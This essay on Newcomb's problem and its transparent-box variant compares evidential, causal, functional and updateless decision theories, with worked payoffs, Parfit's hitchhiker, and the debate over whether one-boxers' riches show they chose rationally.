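# Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the Objection from Rewards Tied to a Named Decision Theory

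## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose given their beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first wrote about it in a 1969 essay. A reliable predictor rewards people she expects to turn down a sure $1,000, so those who turn it down usually end up rich. Some philosophers take their wealth as a sign that they chose well. Others answer that the predictor is rewarding a mistake, and that she could just as easily have paid the followers of any other theory. The disagreement is sharpest in a later version where you see the contents of both boxes before you choose, but the theories and most of the arithmetic come from the original.

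### The two boxes

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor studied you and forecast your choice. She put the million in box B if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. Her forecasts have been right 99% of the time. She has now left, and you know all of this.

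| | She predicted one-boxing (box B is full) | She predicted two-boxing (box B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick put no figure on the predictor's accuracy. In his 1974 restatement, which fills most of Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he asks only that you have "enormous confidence" in her. He also closes a loophole by having her leave the box empty if she expects you to base your choice on some random event. The 99% figure follows *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), as does the convention that dollars measure utility, so that $2,000 matters to you exactly twice as much as $1,000.

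### Good news and good consequences

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, given all you know. To score an act *a*, you take each possible outcome *o*, weight its utility U(*o*) by the probability of *o* conditional on your doing *a*, and add up the results:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

If you learned that you had one-boxed, you would be 99% confident that box B was full. If you learned that you had two-boxed, you would be 99% confident that it was empty. So:

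- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The gap is so wide that the predictor barely needs to beat chance. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out the break-even accuracy, which is 0.5005. A probability conditional on *a* is undefined if *a* has probability zero, so an agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot calculate an expected value for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent two-boxes, and that some refinements of EDT also two-box for a related reason. Below, "EDT" without qualification refers to the plain version, with an agent who has not made up her mind.

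The argument for two-boxing makes no use of the 99%. It is an argument from dominance, and it runs like this:

1. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and nothing you do now changes which.
2. If box B is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking box B alone gets you $1,000,000.
3. If box B is empty, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 and taking box B alone gets you nothing.
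4. So in either case you are $1,000 better off taking both.
5. If one act does better than another in every possible state of the world, and your choice has no influence on which state obtains, you should choose the better act.
6. So you should take both boxes.

Step 5 needs its clause about influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He is mistaken because studying changes his chances of passing. One-boxers have claimed that the two-boxer makes the same mistake. Many of Gardner's correspondents held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and in Newcomb's problem they are not, since one-boxing makes a full box much more probable.

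Nozick had considered this reply in 1969 and rejected it with a counterexample. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also disposes its carriers to academic work. T did not have the gene. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball to avoid dying young. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's career correlates with who his father is but has no influence on it. So correlation alone cannot be enough to make the dominance principle inapplicable.

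The predictor may not be like the gene in the ways that matter. Nozick warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by producing an easy one with the same structure, because whatever makes one case hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers the parallel therefore has to explain why the difference does not matter. This is still the weakest point in the case for two-boxing, and the newer theories target it.

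Causal decision theory (CDT) builds the dominance verdict into a general rule: choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. David Lewis's version of 1981 is the easiest to work with. Let each *K* be a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. Then

U(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *a*)

The probabilities of the hypotheses do not vary with the act. In Newcomb's problem they come down to two, box B full and box B empty. Write *q* for the probability you give to a full box:

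- One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*. Robert Stalnaker proposed another formulation, which uses the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, this state would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Brian Skyrms has a version closer to Lewis's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formulations give the same recommendation in cases like this one.

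A follower of CDT who knows herself well expects to two-box, so she is 99% confident that box B is empty and sets *q* at 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, the same figure that EDT gives. The theories differ on what she would have had by one-boxing, which is $990,000 according to EDT and $10,000 according to CDT. It is a mistake to accuse a two-boxer of trying to outwit the predictor, because, as Nozick noted, people who accept the dominance argument fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is best.

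### How opinion divides

Nozick wrote in 1969 that the people he asked find the answer obvious but "divide almost evenly" over what it is (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Philosophers today lean toward taking two boxes, but readers of *Scientific American* leaned toward one. Of their first 148 letters, 89 favored one box and 37 favored two, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up.

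Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 39.0% of respondents to the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run in October and November 2020, accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes and 31.2% toward taking one, while 30.2% gave some other answer. Two-boxing has a modest plurality among those with an opinion. The percentages exclude people who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it to answer, who made up roughly 700 of the 1,785 people who completed the survey, based on the reported counts. Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed it. Bourget and Chalmers also warn against comparing these figures with the main results of their 2009 survey, which drew on a narrower group of departments and counted answers differently.

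### Choosing the output of a procedure

For a long time there were two main theories, one for each answer to the survey question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later proposed functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or accurately predicts it. The procedure is treated as a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into an act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think of the agent and the predictor's model of her in the same way. When a follower of FDT imagines two-boxing, she imagines her procedure giving that output. She lets everything that depends on the output change with it, including the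 forecast, and holds the rest of the world fixed. Calculated this way, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she one-boxes.

A follower of FDT gets the same figures as EDT by different reasoning, as a medical case shows. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and that smoking does not cause cancer. A follower of plain EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, as a follower of CDT does, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and would be there whatever her decision procedure output. One-boxers can therefore reply to Nozick that the man with two possible fathers should go to graduate school, but that you should still leave the $1,000, because the predictor, unlike a gene, works out what you will decide.

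In symbols, FDT looks only slightly different from CDT. One common formalisation of CDT uses Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value, updates everything causally downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. A follower of CDT maximises E(V | do(my act = *a*)), where V is the utility she ends up with, while a follower of FDT maximises E(V | do(the output of my procedure = *a*)).

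The second expression has a serious problem. If your procedure, given your beliefs and goals, outputs "one-box", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 makes 7336. To weigh up two-boxing, you then have to ask what would happen if the procedure gave an output that it could not give. At every choice, FDT relies on such suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles, but there is no agreed account of how to reason with them.

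Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's "main drawback" relative to CDT, though they regard it as a technical gap and not a philosophical one. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas a follower of FDT may be nearly certain that she will one-box and must still work out what would follow if she did not. Yudkowsky and Soares also show that it does not help to ask "what if I used a different procedure?" instead. The predictor modelled the procedure you actually have, so you would still need to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that procedure behaved differently.

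In practice, they give the agent a diagram of which things depend on the output of her procedure, and calculate from there. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover the right diagram by observation and experiment, as she can with ordinary causes. This matters little in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the forecast tracks the agent's reasoning. Without such a stipulation, it is much less clear what FDT implies.

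Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, starts from a different question, how you should use your observations. It says to follow the policy that was best by the probabilities you held before you observed anything, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation you might make. You keep using those probabilities even after you learn more, and you compare policies by imagining that your policy varies, along with whatever depends on it. The predictor forecasts what your policy will lead you to do, so a one-boxing policy goes with a full box 99% of the time. Its expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for a two-boxing policy. Updating on what you see would make no difference here, because the $1,000 in box A is there whatever she predicted. It does make a difference when box B is transparent as well.

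UDT and FDT are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer a form of FDT that ranks policies, and MacDermott and colleagues read UDT as relying on the same logical kind of dependence, though they caution that neither theory has a full formal definition. If so, UDT shares FDT's problem with impossible suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a hybrid that avoids this problem, "updateless CDT", which ranks policies by their ordinary causal effects. Your policy helped cause the forecast, so this theory also favours one-boxing. A traditional follower of CDT will object that by the time you face the boxes, you can no longer change the policy that the predictor studied.

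### Acts, policies and theories

That complaint is about what a decision theory should rank, and the whole dispute depends on that question. An act is something you do on one occasion, such as picking up box B and leaving box A where it is. A policy also covers occasions that may never arise, because it fixes what you would have done had you seen something else. A decision theory is a standard for picking out the right act or policy in any problem, given the agent's beliefs, wants and options.

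One can hold any of these constant while changing another. Followers of EDT, FDT and UDT all one-box in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. Someone who one-boxes because she hates carrying things is just as likely to find the million, because the predictor forecasts what people will do, not their reasons for doing it. Judgements about a disposition and about the act it leads to can also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of CDT on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, if you have the chance before the predictor studies you, but still irrational to one-box when the time comes. A follower of FDT would see this as an admission that CDT is flawed, while a follower of CDT would say that what sort of person to become and which boxes to take are separate questions, and that the defence answers both correctly.

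In the standard problem, it is easy to confuse the question of which act to choose with the question of which policy to choose, because what you see doesn't depend on the predictor's prediction and the two choices amount to the same thing. Making box B transparent makes what you see depend on the prediction.

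## The version in which both boxes are transparent

Suppose now that you can see into both boxes. Box A holds $1,000, as before, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she expected you to take only that box on seeing it full. Her predictions are right 99% of the time, and you know how she works. You see the million in box B. Should you take only that box, or both?

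The predictor decides whether to fill box B by forecasting what you would do if you saw it full. She makes this forecast even for people who will never see a full box, and what you would do on seeing an empty one has no effect on it. If she expects you to take both boxes on seeing the million, she leaves box B empty, so you never get the chance to prove her wrong. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, remarks that some people who found the box empty have been indignant. They were probably mistaken about what they would have done with a full box, given how accurate her forecasts were when they could be tested.

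The 99% accuracy must also hold separately for people who would leave the $1,000 and for people who would take it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states the corresponding requirement for the original problem, where a good overall success rate would not be enough. If 99 people in every 100 would take both boxes, a predictor could be right 99% of the time by never putting the larger prize in its box, without examining anyone, so nobody would have a reason to one-box.

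### Who stated which version

The idea of letting the agent look before choosing is about as old as CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to a variant in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, published in 1978 after a discussion paper of the same title circulated in January 1976. In their variant, the subject first takes whatever is in the opaque box and sees what it is, then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. The box isn't transparent, but he knows its contents when he chooses. The sentence Greene quotes changes the order of events but adds no new rule for filling the box, so it leaves open what the predictor should do if the subject's decision depends on what he finds.

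Greene also gives a version without boxes, adapted from a story by the decision theorist James Joyce. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. In the transparent variant, before you answer, he tells you whether he made the deposit. When the problem is told this way, it is hard to see what good refusing the bill could do.

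Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) supplied the conditional filling rule. Drescher's predictor works out what the agent would do if she were shown the million, whether or not she will be shown it. He also considers a predictor who follows this rule with 99% probability and does the reverse otherwise, and he argues that you should still leave the $1,000 if you see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Drescher and use his rule. Greene names a different originator, but the attributions are compatible, because Gibbard and Harper described an agent who chooses with the contents known and Drescher added a rule for how the predictor treats every such agent.

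Some later writers use a simpler rule. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's version, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a demon puts in the million if she has predicted that the participant will one-box, with no mention of what the participant sees. MacDermott and colleagues draw separate diagrams for a predictor who forecasts the agent's decision rule and one who forecasts the decision itself. Greene warns that David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome use "transparency" to mean that others can predict the agent, not that she can see into the boxes.

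### The agent who defeats every forecast

The simpler rule is harmless in the original problem. In its strictest form, the rule is that box B is full if and only if the agent will in fact take only box B. But when the boxes are transparent, an agent can be contrary, taking both boxes if she sees that box B is full and only box B if she sees that it is empty.

1. Suppose the predictor fills box B. The agent sees the million and takes both boxes, so by the rule the box should have been empty.
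2. Suppose the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent takes the empty box and leaves the $1,000, so by the rule the box should have been full.
3. The predictor has no third option. So she cannot keep to the rule with this agent.

The argument Arbital gives doesn't depend on any weakness in the predictor. Even if she knows everything about the agent, her forecast will be wrong, because the contents of a transparent box reveal it and this agent does the opposite of what she forecasts.

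The simpler rule has trouble even if we exclude the contrary agent as a fool for taking an empty box and leaving $1,000 behind. A much more sensible person might take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Whichever forecast the predictor makes about her, she makes it come true. The rule therefore allows box B to be either full or empty, and doesn't determine whether she leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. This defect seems to me more serious, because someone might actually recommend her policy.

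Drescher's rule handles both agents. The contrary agent would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves box B empty, and she then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction was correct, because it was about what she would do if she saw the box full. The sensible agent would take only box B if she saw the million, so the predictor fills it. The payoff now depends in every case on the agent's policy and on whether the predictor happens to be right.

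Schwarz's version avoids outright contradiction because his demon acts on a prediction that may be false. She always mispredicts contrary participants, but this barely lowers her accuracy if there are few of them. However, his rule can change what a follower of FDT does on seeing an empty box. If a participant would take only box B whatever they saw, an accurate demon will predict this and fill the box. This is a reason to adopt a policy of leaving the $1,000 even when box B is empty. Drescher's rule gives no such reason, because the predictor ignores what you would do in that case. Schwarz claims that if you see an empty box in the transparent problem, you fare better with CDT than with FDT. This may be true under his rule, but under the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a follower of FDT who sees an empty box takes both boxes, just as a follower of CDT does.

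An agent who can see the prediction can also use it to forecast other events. Arbital describes an agent who has until the evening to choose and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. If she sees a full box in the morning, the predictor expects her to one-box, and so expects the index to rise. She can borrow heavily, buy options that pay off if it does, and make far more than a million dollars. Nozick's clause against random choices would rule this out if we extended it to choices based on share prices. The rest of this section assumes that you decide by thinking about the boxes.

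### Why the predictor has to make mistakes

Suppose that the predictor could not be wrong. If you see the million, it follows that you will take only box B, so what you see rules out taking both. A follower of EDT can't calculate what would happen if you did, because two-boxing when box B is full has probability zero. Arbital excludes infallible predictors for this reason, as a distraction from the question of what to choose. The online essay *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, however, sets the problem with a perfect predictor.

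The difficulty disappears if the predictor has a 1% error rate. An agent who imagines seeing that box B is full and taking both boxes can then suppose that the predictor made a mistake, so she doesn't have to suppose that she is hallucinating the money.

Such mistakes may be common among the people who see a full box. Suppose that, of 10,000 people, 100 would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million and 9,900 would take it. A predictor who is 99% reliable with each group fills the box for 99 of the 100 and, by mistake, for 99 of the 9,900. Half of the people who see a full box then take both boxes. So if you see the million, you can't conclude that you will almost certainly one-box unless you also know something about yourself or the people the predictor usually deals with.

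A second reason to keep the predictor fallible is the way she might make her predictions. Neal argues that in the original problem, she could be nearly perfect only by simulating your thoughts. He adds that on a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, the view that anything that works like your mind has experiences like yours), you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. He concludes that CDT then recommends one-boxing, because if you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill the real box.

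The same reasoning applies to transparent boxes. If you see a full box B, you may be a simulation of yourself that the predictor is showing an imaginary million to find out what you do. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if you are the real person and costs the real person about $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. If the simulated you cares about the real one's money, a chance of about one in a thousand that you are the simulation is enough to make one-boxing the better act by CDT's own standard. However, the problem on which the theories disagree is a different one. To distinguish the two, we can assume that the predictor relies on something cruder than simulation, such as your record and your answers to a questionnaire, and that you are sure you are the real person.

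### Why CDT and EDT both take the thousand

The causal argument for taking both boxes hardly changes. If you see the million in box B, nothing you do will remove it, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Taking both also gets you $1,000 more if you see that box B is empty. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes in either case, and she no longer has to consider both possible states of box B, because she can see what it contains.

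A follower of EDT one-boxed in the original problem, because one-boxing was strong evidence that box B was full. Here she already has better evidence. Her calculation goes like this:

1. She conditions on everything she knows, which now includes the fact that box B is full.
2. Given that fact, the probability that box B is full is 1 if she one-boxes and 1 if she two-boxes.
3. So one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000.
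4. She takes both boxes.

Learning that she was about to two-box would still suggest to her that the predictor had made a mistake in her case. But this news has no value to her, since the money is there either way. As in the original problem, the argument assumes that she gives two-boxing a probability above zero.

The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she leaves the box empty for followers of both theories 99% of the time. For followers of EDT, this is a large loss that comes purely from being able to see into the box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, wearing it returns the follower to the original problem, where she expects $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. Economists usually hold that free information can't make a rational agent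 expect to do worse, since she can always ignore it, but a follower of EDT can't ignore what is in the box.

EDT's pair of answers is also awkward because it violates a principle that Greene mentions and that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve endorse. Under this principle, if you lack some information, but can work out that you would prefer a particular option whatever it turned out to be, you should choose that option now. In the original problem, a follower of EDT knows that she would want both boxes whether she saw a full box or an empty one, yet she takes one. Greene notes that the principle, restricted to cases where your act has no causal influence on the facts you lack, requires only that you answer both versions of the problem the same way. CDT meets this requirement by taking both boxes each time. FDT meets it when the million is visible, by taking one box there and in the original,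 but departs from it before an empty box. A defender of EDT will reject the restriction to causal influence and say that evidential independence matters instead. This position is consistent, but it means she would prefer not to see what is in the boxes before choosing.

### Why FDT and UDT leave it

A follower of FDT uses the observation differently. Her decision procedure has an output for seeing a full box and an output for seeing an empty one, and the two may be the same. When she sees the million, she learns that she is now choosing the output for a full box. The predictor's forecast depends on that output, so she lets the forecast vary with it when she compares her options.

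Write *q* for the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the comparison as follows:

- If her output for a full box is to one-box, the predictor foresees this and fills the box 99% of the time, which gives her $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability *q*. The total is $990,000 + *q* × $10.
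- If her output for a full box is to two-box, the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty 99% of the time, which gives her $1,000 with probability *q*. In the other 1% of cases the box is full and she gets $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + *q* × $990.

One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 whatever the value of *q*, which is in fact 1, so she leaves the $1,000. If she sees an empty box, she is choosing her output for an empty box. The predictor ignored that output, so she takes the $1,000.

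Oddly, she looks at a full box and, when she considers taking both, imagines a situation in which the box is probably empty. Schwarz thinks this is where the theory goes wrong. You can see the million in the box, and he calls a recommendation that treats this as irrelevant "insane". Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius used the same word for people who one-box here. Schwarz admits, though, that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from premises the other side would accept.

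MacDermott and colleagues argue that FDT one-boxes here because its follower does not condition on what she sees when she scores her options, not because of FDT's unusual idea of logical dependence. Updateless CDT would one-box here too. Timeless decision theory, an ancestor of FDT, complicates this analysis a little. According to Arbital, a form of it that does update on observations also one-boxes, on the grounds that if its procedure had output "take both boxes", box B would have been empty. Both routes to one-boxing require the agent to give up the visible fact that the box is full while she imagines two-boxing, whereas CDT and EDT hold that fact fixed.

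UDT reaches the same choice by scoring whole policies with the probabilities that you had before you looked. There are two things you might see and two things you might do about each, so there are four policies:

| Policy | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if box B is full, two-box if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box whatever you see | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
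| Two-box whatever you see | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if box B is full, one-box if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

UDT recommends one-boxing when box B is full and two-boxing when it is empty. The response to a full box accounts for nearly all of the difference in expected payoff between policies. If your policy is to one-box when box B is full, taking the $1,000 when it is empty adds only $10, because you see an empty box only when the predictor makes a mistake. If your policy is to two-box when box B is full, taking the $1,000 when it is empty adds $990, because you will usually find it empty.

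The ranking doesn't require an especially good predictor. The policy at the top of the table beats the policy of always two-boxing as long as the predictor's reliability is above roughly 0.50025. This threshold is slightly lower than the one for EDT to favour one-boxing in the original problem.

A follower of CDT or EDT can accept every number in the table but will say that once you have seen the million, you should cross out all the outcomes in which box B is empty. The remaining payoffs are $1,000,000 for the policies that one-box when box B is full and $1,001,000 for the policies that two-box when it is full. The dispute is over whether the outcomes you have ruled out by looking should still count when you choose.

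### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people find it obvious that you should take both boxes when the million is visible. A story from Derek Parfit has nearly the same structure, but many people have the opposite intuition about it. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city, but only if you agree to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you have arrived, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Many people feel that you should still pay her after you reach the city.

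A follower of CDT doesn't pay, since the ride is over and paying gains her nothing. A follower of EDT doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is in the city, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. A follower of FDT would pay, so she usually gets the ride.

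Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in the transparent problem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws the same parallel, and according to Arbital no decision theory disputes that the structures are similar. The elements match up like this:

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| The driver judges whether you would pay once in the city | The predictor judges whether you would one-box on seeing a full box |
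| She drives you to the city | She puts $1,000,000 in box B |
| You find yourself in the city | You see that box B is full |
| You pay the $1,000 | You leave the $1,000 in box A |
| You keep the $1,000 | You take both boxes |
| She leaves you in the desert | She leaves box B empty |

The payoffs match as well. If reaching the city and keeping your money is valued at $0, then reaching it and paying is valued at −$1,000, and being left behind at −$1,000,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time about both people who would pay and people who wouldn't, a policy of paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and a policy of not paying has an expected value of −$990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each gives $990,010 and $11,000, the expected values of one-boxing only when you see a full box and of two-boxing whatever you see.

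The other two policies in the table have no counterpart in the hitchhiker story, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has nobody to pay and so nothing to decide. The story therefore can't include a contrary agent, and there is no need to choose a filling rule.

The driver's method also differs from the predictor's. A lie detector picks up whether you believe what you are saying. You could sincerely intend to pay and then change your mind in the city, so the driver could judge your honesty correctly and still not get her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the hitchhiker is smart enough to know what she will do when she arrives. Without that assumption, a follower of CDT who misjudges herself gets the ride and keeps the money. The predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the choice itself, so a mistaken belief about what you will do shouldn't help you.

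People probably react differently to the two cases mainly because the hitchhiker has made a promise to someone who then saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that the story has moral overtones. They suggest that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes because the money or the desert may seem more vivid, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

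I don't think that follows. Someone who pays because she owes the driver has a reason that doesn't apply to the two boxes, so she can consistently pay in one case and take the $1,000 in the other. The cases are equivalent only if the hitchhiker cares just about her own survival and money and feels no obligation, and then it is much less obvious that she should pay.

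## The argument from riches and the demand for equal opportunity

In the transparent problem, people who would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box end up far richer, on average, than people who would take it. One-boxers first argued from such a gap in the original problem. Lewis reports in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that they taunted two-boxers like himself by asking why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich.

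### From wealth to rationality

For the original problem, the argument from riches goes like this:

1. People who one-box end up far richer, on average, than people who two-box.
2. Anyone who understands the problem can work this out before choosing.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. It is irrational to choose an option that foreseeably does worse than another option you have.
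5. So two-boxing is irrational, and a theory that recommends it is mistaken.

This follows a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012, which Weatherson quotes and attacks in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024). Hardly anyone disputes steps 1 and 2. The difficulty is that "does worse" in step 4 could mean worse than other people did by choosing differently, or worse than you would have done by choosing differently yourself. On the second reading, a two-boxer never does worse, because she would have had $1,000 less if she had taken only box B.

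On the first reading, step 4 comes close to assuming EDT. Wells makes this point in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (*Mind*, 2019) about versions of the argument on which you should maximise "expected return". An act's expected return is calculated from how people who do it usually fare, and this is the quantity you should maximise according to EDT. He thinks one-boxers should use an inference to the best explanation instead. They would argue that followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, and that the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version is fairer because two-boxers can try to give a better explanation.

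In the transparent version of the problem, both boxes are transparent and "one-box" means "one-box on seeing a full box". Steps 1 to 3 are as true as before. But followers of EDT now take both boxes, as followers of CDT do, so step 5 counts against both theories. Anyone who uses the argument to defend EDT in the original problem has to explain why it doesn't refute EDT here.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) presents this challenge as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, and credits the argument to Gibbard and Harper. Both women once played a game with two transparent boxes and found the large one empty. Another contestant, Fred, saw $1 million in his large box, took only that box and went home richer than either of them. Erica agrees that Fred was wrong to leave the $1,000. Chloe asks why Erica's riches are evidence of rationality if Fred's are not.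 Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence about what was in front of them, whereas she and Chloe faced the same choice in the original game.

Ahmed took this line in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Schwarz discusses in his blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*. Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. If she sees an empty box, a million is not a foreseeable result of anything she might do. Schwarz replies that this amounts to judging a theory by the expected payoff of its advice, calculated from conditional probabilities at the moment of choice. EDT passes that test by definition, so the argument from riches no longer gives it independent support.

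A variant from Wells raises a further problem for a follower of EDT who relies on the argument from riches. You can look into the box for free or pay a small fee to choose without looking, and the predictor has forecast only whether you will one-box or two-box. A follower of EDT pays the fee, just as she would pay for a blindfold, and ends up richer on average than a follower of CDT. But someone who looks and takes only box B anyway is richer than both, because she gets the same millions without paying the fee. Wells calls this person's theory "insane", since she would take an empty box and leave $1,000 beside it. Under Drescher's filling rule, she could get the same millions without being willing to take an empty box.

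### Irrationality rewarded in advance

Gibbard and Harper gave the two-boxer's classic answer in 1978. They wrote that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agreed, arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose there were no millions to be had, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He suggested the word "pre-rewarded" to avoid implying that the irrational choice caused the reward. James Joyce endorsed the same reply in 1999. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls it the "opportunity defence".

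Wells describes a game in which the defence is plainly correct, to show that it is not ad hoc. The boxes are as in the original problem, but an observer replaces the predictor and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges your eyes to be blue. Every month, blue-eyed Blue one-boxes and nearly always makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green two-boxes and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he throws away $1,000 each time, and Green could not have done better. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He says that one-boxers are rich because they tend to have this property, just as Blue is rich because of his eyes.

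The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the neural property may be part of what makes someone a one-boxer, while Green's eyes have nothing to do with how he makes decisions. He would have been poorer if he had been a lifelong one-boxer.

Ahmed attacks the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get the million. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will, in which someone acts of his own accord while a bystander, Black, stands ready to step in at the first sign that he is about to do otherwise. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise, even though Black never stepped in. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press one button for $1,000 or another for nothing. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always appears a few seconds before anyone decides to press the worthless button. If the chip detects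 the pattern, Black rigs the machine so that both buttons pay an extra $1,000,000. Jones never shows the pattern, presses the $1,000 button and gets $1,000. Ahmed's argument is then short:

1. Jones had an opportunity to press the worthless button, since nobody was stopping him.
2. He had no opportunity to press it without getting the million, since Black would have seen to that.
3. So he had an opportunity to get the million.

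The second step depends on the usual verdict on Frankfurt's examples, and Ahmed claims only that people who accept that verdict must give up the opportunity defence in this case. A two-boxer can also resist the first step. The pattern has to appear before the decision, and once it has failed to appear, Jones may no longer be able to press the worthless button in time. Ahmed anticipates this objection. The argument also doesn't carry over easily to the transparent problem. It requires a sign that always precedes the unprofitable choice, but the predictor makes mistakes. It would also be odd to say that someone who sees an empty box still has an opportunity to find a million in it.

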